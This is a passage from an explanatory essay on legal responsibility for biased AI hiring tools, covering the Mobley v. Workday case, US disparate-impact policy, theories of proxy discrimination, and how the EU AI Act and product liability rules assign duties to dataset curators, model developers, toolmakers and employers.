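No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or whether the company acted as its customers' agent. A higher court could also disagree with Lin on the age claim, because federal appeals courts for two other regions have held that the law on age discrimination doesn't let applicants claim disparate impact.

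### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley early in the case. It cited its guidance on testing hiring software for adverse impact, but later deleted that guidance. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports.

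The order binds federal agencies, but a president cannot repeal a statute. Title VII still prohibits disparate impact, so applicants can still sue and win. Fisher Phillips, an American employment law firm, therefore expects federal agencies to bring few or no new cases, and states and private plaintiffs to bring more. Courts can also still draw on the EEOC's older views. When Lin ruled in March 2026 that applicants can claim disparate impact by age, she found the agency's long-standing interpretation persuasive.

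The loss of federal enforcement still matters because an agency can demand a company's records and investigate a practice that no single applicant knows about. A private plaintiff has to find a lawyer and get through years of motions before seeing much evidence. Mobley's case is almost four years old and has not reached trial.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Together with Lin's agency theory, such a rule would let an applicant pursue both the company that built a tool and the one that relied on it.

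### Should the law judge AI by objective standards?

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin make a general case for rules that do not depend on intent. Under many laws, liability depends on what someone intended or knew. They argue that AI programs do not have intentions the way people do. A company that replaced its employees with programs could therefore escape liability for acts that would have been unlawful if employees had done them on purpose.

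Ayres and Balkin's solution is to hold the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI to objective standards, which judge conduct without looking into anyone's mind. They compare this to holding employers responsible for what their employees do. Negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care, and strict liability does not require even carelessness. The law can also presume that people intend the foreseeable results of what they do. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, a court can ask whether the company took reasonable steps to prevent such inventions, since it makes little sense to ask whether the chatbot knew the statement was false.

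The argument holds even if an AI system could have aims. A hiring tool that lowers Nigerian applicants' scores harms them just as much if it has beliefs, and the developer is still the one that can test it. Disparate impact is already an objective standard, so employment law shows what the proposal looks like in practice and where people object to it.

The main objection to liability for outcomes is that an employer that fears a lawsuit over a racial gap may quietly adjust scores until the groups pass at equal rates, which means treating individuals differently because of their race. Justice Antonin Scalia raised this worry in a 2009 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a fire department promotion exam because too few minority candidates had done well. Trump's 2025 order relies on the same worry.

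This is a real risk where the cause of a gap is unknown or very costly to remove. The risk is much smaller for accents, because a developer can have the model score a corrected transcript instead of the sound, without knowing anyone's ethnicity or aiming at a particular pass rate. The defence of business necessity also protects an employer whose test measures something the job requires. Still, a rule based only on the size of the gap would punish some employers for inequalities they did not create, so the standard should include what a reasonable employer could have found out and changed.

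Objective standards should also not entirely replace questions about intent. In Lin's example, the vendor that secretly rejects graduates of historically black colleges has done something worse than a vendor whose tool rejects them by accident, even if the same people lose the same jobs. American law can mark the difference by continuing to apply disparate treatment to the first vendor and disparate impact to the second.

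### When does a neutral feature stand in for ethnicity?

Workday says its technology considers only qualifications. But a program that never receives an applicant's race may still use a college, a postcode or a turn of phrase that carries much of the same information. If its developer removes one of these features, the program will usually use another that works almost as well. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) treats even hedging, as in "I think", as a possible proxy, because some groups hedge more than others.

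Almost every feature correlates with ethnicity to some extent, so correlation alone can't make a feature a proxy. *Why the Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) sorts accounts of what does into three families. The first is statistical. Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz call a feature a proxy if it predicts an outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. Suppose a life insurer may not use genetic information but charges more to members of a Facebook support group for a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because members tend to have the genes, so it is a proxy.

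This statistical test misses a case that most people would want it to catch. A bank's program uses postcodes to predict who will repay a loan, and it rejects a disproportionate share of Black and Latino borrowers. Because postcodes also reflect wealth and income, they would help predict repayment even among people of the same race, so under the test they are not a proxy for race.

The second family looks at why a feature is connected with a group. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson defends a version in *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025). On her account, a feature is a proxy if past discrimination against a group explains why using it picks out the people it does, whatever the developer intended. Postcodes qualify because discrimination helped determine where Black Americans live. In the article's subtitle, "Proxies Aren't Intentional, They're Intentional", the second "intentional" has the philosophical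 sense of "about something". In her view, a postcode can be about race because of its history, much as a word has a meaning whatever a speaker has in mind.

Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, once proposed a theory similar to Johnson's but now thinks it misses other cases. The members of the Facebook group came together for comfort and information, and they would probably have done so even in a society that had never discriminated against anyone for their genes. Under Johnson's theory, membership in the group is therefore not a proxy, although it seems to be an obvious one.

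In the third family, the outcome depends on intent. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for state jobs. About 98% of the state's veterans were men, but the Court upheld the law because the legislature had not adopted it in order to keep women out. Attorney General Pam Bondi's guidance of July 2025 applies a similar test to organisations that receive federal money. It treats neutral criteria such as "lived experience" as unlawful proxies if someone chose them to help or harm a group. Under this guidance and the retreat from disparate impact, a university that prefers applicants with a certain background to admit more minorities risks a federal case, while an employer whose software excludes minorities by accident does not.

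Hellman doubts that there is a single correct theory to discover. She argues that calling a feature a proxy for ethnicity means that a decision based on it should be judged as if it were based on ethnicity itself. Whether that is right depends on what makes discrimination wrong and why the law protects some traits and not others. Hellman therefore considers a feature's causal history relevant only if the best account of discrimination makes it so, whereas Johnson thinks that history determines whether the feature is a proxy.

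It is hard to say whether an accent is a proxy for national origin. If a model learned from the ratings of recruiters who disliked foreigners, then discrimination explains its low scores for accented speakers, and Johnson would presumably call the accent a proxy. If the model was trained on few recordings of Nigerians and transcribes their speech badly, the answer depends on why the recordings were scarce, which may be impossible to trace. Hellman allows that some features are part of a protected trait instead of proxies for it. Many people would say this of an accent, since it is one of the main ways others recognise where someone comes from. On that view, an employer that knowingly scores accents is already judging people by national origin.

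Workday's software allegedly uses gaps in employment, and whether a gap counts as a proxy for disability depends on the theory. People with cancer have gaps because treatment takes time, not because anyone discriminated against them, so Johnson's theory may not count a gap as a proxy. The statistical test may not either, because parents and former prisoners also have gaps. Hellman's approach could, if the purpose of disability law is to stop employers from penalising people for being ill. The applicants can claim disparate impact without settling this question, by showing that the software screens out people with disabilities without a good reason.

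Developers have to decide which features to use before philosophers and judges agree about discrimination. Johnson's approach gives them more guidance than Hellman's because it gives them something definite to investigate, the history of each feature, though that history can be very hard to establish when there are thousands of features. Testing whether a feature lowers one group's scores, and whether the job requires it, will catch many cases under either theory.

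### Does the public blame a company less for a biased algorithm?

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies in which they told people about a company whose hiring process discriminated against women. The discrimination came from an algorithm in some versions and from a person in others. When it came from an algorithm, people felt less outrage and were less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. The participants included tech workers, who might have been expected to know that people build and choose such software.

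People were less angry about discrimination by an algorithm because they attributed less prejudice to it. They seem to have looked for a belief like that of Mr. T, the evaluator who thought women were bad at mathematics, and found none. It is reasonable to be less angry at software than at a bigot, but the company's responsibility doesn't depend on whether its software is prejudiced. On this point, people's reaction differs from the law on disparate impact. People also praised companies less when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did, so they weren't simply being lenient towards companies that use AI.

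These studies concerned gender discrimination by imaginary employers, and people could react more strongly to ethnic discrimination by a real company. If the effect carries over, companies have an unfortunate incentive to let software screen applicants. A manager who admitted distrusting foreign accents would cause a scandal, but a model with the same bias might cause only mild disapproval.

People also need to know what happened before they can be outraged by it. Experts quoted by Claims Journal think there have been few lawsuits over hiring software partly because applicants often don't know that an employer used it. A court let Mobley's case proceed in 2024 partly because he could point to more than 100 rejections, some in the middle of the night. Someone with a Nigerian accent who fails a single recorded interview can't show a court a pattern like that.

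## European Union rules: duties on developers, deployers and data

Someone with access to the software could look for such a pattern. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to look for it in certain uses of AI before anyone complains. Most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

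These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are defined mainly by their use. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk because the Act's Annex III lists employment. An autocomplete tool that suggests Christmas to Indian writers is not listed. For the listed uses, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

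### Examining data for bias

Article 10 binds the "provider" of a high-risk system. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and markets it under their own name (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Both the developer of a language model and a toolmaker that builds a product on someone else's model are therefore providers, but normally only the toolmaker is the provider of a recruitment tool.

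The provider must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate measures against them. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data must also reflect the geographical and contextual setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. This requirement comes closer to covering cultural bias. A company that sold Finnish employers a tool tested only on American CVs would have trouble complying, even if no ethnic group did worse than another. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

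Testing for bias often requires data that EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process, such as data about ethnic origin, religion or health. A company can't check whether a tool rejects Roma applicants more often, for example, without knowing which applicants are Roma. A new Article 4a, which already applies, makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The original Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extended it to employers and others who use such systems, and to providers and deployers of other systems and models. Anyone using the exception must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, delete it once the bias is corrected, and record why other data would not be enough.

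That last condition may be hard to meet. A company that can test its tool with cloned voices, as researchers did for accents, does not need to know real applicants' ethnicity, but it would still need real data to learn how the tool treats the people who actually apply. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 keeping the requirement that such processing be strictly necessary, and the final text does. The digital rights group EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) nevertheless lists sensitive data among the areas where the Omnibus weakens or complicates safeguards.

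For systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data to check for bias, such as a chatbot treating Muslims worse, but states that it creates no obligation to check. A developer that uses the data without meeting the conditions risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover under data protection law.

### What developers of general-purpose models must disclose

Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to do so (European Commission, 2025). The summary mainly serves purposes other than finding bias, such as helping copyright holders (European Commission, *General FAQ*) and supporting data protection (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI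 models*). A summary might reveal that a model learned mostly from American websites, but the developer does not have to measure the effect.

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out two further duties. A developer must document the model for the authorities, and under Annex XI this documentation should cover methods for detecting identifiable biases, where applicable. The developer must also give toolmakers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII, which lists the minimum information for toolmakers, does not mention bias, so the company that most needs to know about a bias may not learn of it. Developers of free, open models must still provide the summary, but they are exempt from both of these duties unless their model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk".

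Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, and recital 110 of the Act lists harmful bias and discrimination as an example. This is the closest the Act comes to a general duty on bias. But bias is not among the four risks that the official code of practice singles out for special attention, which include cyberattacks and loss of control.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

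### Whose intent matters

None of these duties depends on whether a model has intentions. The Act's definition of an AI system mentions "explicit or implicit objectives", but only to separate AI from other software. The "intended purpose" that makes a system high-risk is the use its provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions and advertising. A provider therefore could not avoid Article 10 by proving that its model has no beliefs or aims.

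A company's own intent can affect the fine. The Commission may fine the developer of a general-purpose model only for an intentional or negligent breach. For toolmakers and employers, intent and negligence are among the circumstances that authorities consider when deciding on a fine, according to the amended articles reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted similar wording in data protection law as requiring at least negligence for a fine, and it might interpret the AI Act the same way. That would protect a toolmaker that missed a bias despite careful testing, but probably not one that never tested.

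### From a skewed model to a rejected applicant

Suppose a non-profit publishes a free collection of mostly American web text. A developer trains a general-purpose model on it, and the model learns to associate confident self-promotion with competence. A toolmaker builds the model into software that scores written interview answers, and a private employer in Belgium buys the software. Applicants of Vietnamese descent score lower on average than others whose answers are just as good.

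| Who | Main duties under the AI Act | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset curator | None | |
| Model developer | Publish the summary, document the model, inform the toolmaker | 2 August 2025 |
| Toolmaker | Examine the data for bias, correct it, show that the tool complies | 2 December 2027 |
| Employer | Oversee and monitor the tool, keep records, inform applicants | 2 December 2027 |

The curator decided what the model would learn from, but it is the only one of the four organisations with no duty to explain its choices. It has no duties under the Act because those fall on "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers, importers and several others but not people who only publish data. If a dataset counts as a "component" of the tool, a company that sold data to the toolmaker might have to agree in writing to provide information and help. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*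 shows that this rule exempts free, open-source components other than general-purpose models.

The developer has to give the toolmaker information but doesn't have to remove the skew. That leaves the toolmaker with the heaviest duties and limited means of fulfilling them. It is unclear how far Article 10 obliges the toolmaker to examine pretraining data that another company collected and may keep secret. For systems developed without training a model, Article 10 covers only the testing data, and a toolmaker that only wrote instructions for an existing model might claim this limit. Even then, it would have to test the tool on data suited to Belgian applicants. No outside assessor has to check the tool before it goes on sale, because among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need one.

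The employer must assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants and workers' representatives that it uses the tool. If it discovers unlawful discrimination, that probably counts as a "serious incident", since the Act's definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The employer would then have to inform the toolmaker and the authorities immediately. Public employers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the tool, but most private ones need not. Human oversight is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people's hiring choices mirrored the models' biases in the University of Washington's experiment.

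An employer can also take on a provider's duties without realising it. If it uses an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants, it changes the chatbot's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave an employer that knows almost nothing about how the model works to meet all of Article 10's requirements without that help.

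Tools released before the rules apply create another gap. If the toolmaker lawfully sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version, and neither it nor its customers have these duties until the design changes significantly. The only exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly. This rewards companies for releasing a tool early and leaving it alone, but few AI products stay unchanged for long, and replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change.

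A rejected applicant can complain to the authorities and, once the rules on high-risk systems apply, ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision. The Act does not provide compensation, so the applicant must seek it under older laws, above all the EU's 2000 directive on racial equality. Like the American rule on disparate impact, the directive covers neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good reason, whatever the employer intended. Once the applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none.

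Those facts are difficult to find. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, though a refusal to disclose any information may count against the employer. The AI Act could help because public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a company's AI documentation when they need it for their work. Since the Omnibus, they have had to request it through the market surveillance authority.

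A Flemish applicant with a modest writing style who got the same low score for the same reason would have no claim for ethnic discrimination, because modest writers are not a protected group. The toolmaker may still have broken the rule that data must suit the setting, but any fine would go to public funds, not to the applicant.

### Product liability and the missing remedy for discrimination

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Older rules still apply to earlier products. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

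An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because the technology is complex. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, so the injured person could claim against the model's developer as well as the company that made the tool. In most countries, a company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

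These provisions would not help the applicant of Vietnamese descent claim for a lost job, because the directive does not count that as damage. It compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Under recital 24, neither discrimination nor purely economic loss triggers liability by itself. An applicant who developed a recognised depressive illness after repeated rejections might have a claim, but would have to show that a recruitment tool's bias made the tool unsafe and caused the illness.

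The directive is more likely to help with another cultural bias, the tendency to give American answers to people elsewhere. If a chatbot told someone in Spain to call 911 and the delay caused a death, the directive would cover that kind of damage. The family might still lose their claim, because recital 13 excludes mere information from the definition of a product, and courts have yet to decide how that applies to a chatbot's wrong answer.

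A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have covered discrimination. It was meant to make it easier to sue under national laws that require fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In certain cases, they would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output, unless the company proved otherwise. One of the Commission's examples was a person who suffers discrimination when an employer recruits with AI. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

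The withdrawal matters more for claims against the toolmaker and the developer than for claims against employers, because equality law already shifts part of the burden of proof to employers. The toolmaker and the developer also know most about the cause of the bias. In the United States, Derek Mobley is trying to hold a vendor liable as the employers' agent. A similar applicant in Europe would have to rely on national law.

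### Do the rules miss most cultural bias?

The European rules on bias mainly protect listed groups in listed uses, and much of the bias researchers have found in generative models falls outside both. The AI Act does not require anyone to correct a preference for Japan, koalas in pictures of Australian politicians, or stories that repeat the same plot for 236 nationalities. Even in hiring, the law's categories do not correspond well to cultural differences. The directive on racial equality does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality, and in 2017 the Court of Justice held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin.

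Defenders of narrow rules can reply that a broader duty would have no workable standard. A recruitment tool can be judged against the demands of the job, but nobody can say how often a chatbot should mention Japan. It wouldn't be sensible to represent countries equally or in proportion to their populations. Officials who could fine a company for cultural imbalance would also gain some control over how models portray their own country, as Chinese officials already have. A broader duty would also add to companies' costs under a law that some people already find excessive. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus only postponed them.

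This is a convincing case against requiring a particular cultural balance, but it is much weaker where a correct answer exists. For example, an emergency number is right or wrong for a given country, so a regulator could require developers to test for such errors without taking a view on culture. Article 10 also shows that lawmakers can require data to fit a setting without prescribing what every setting should look like.

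Where there is no correct answer, the law could still require disclosure. A developer could report how much of its training text came from each country and language, and which countries its model names when a question doesn't specify one. Developers might choose tests that flatter their models, so the regulator would have to specify some of the tests. Developers already have to publish a summary of their training content, and adding these figures would be a small burden compared with the duties that toolmakers face.
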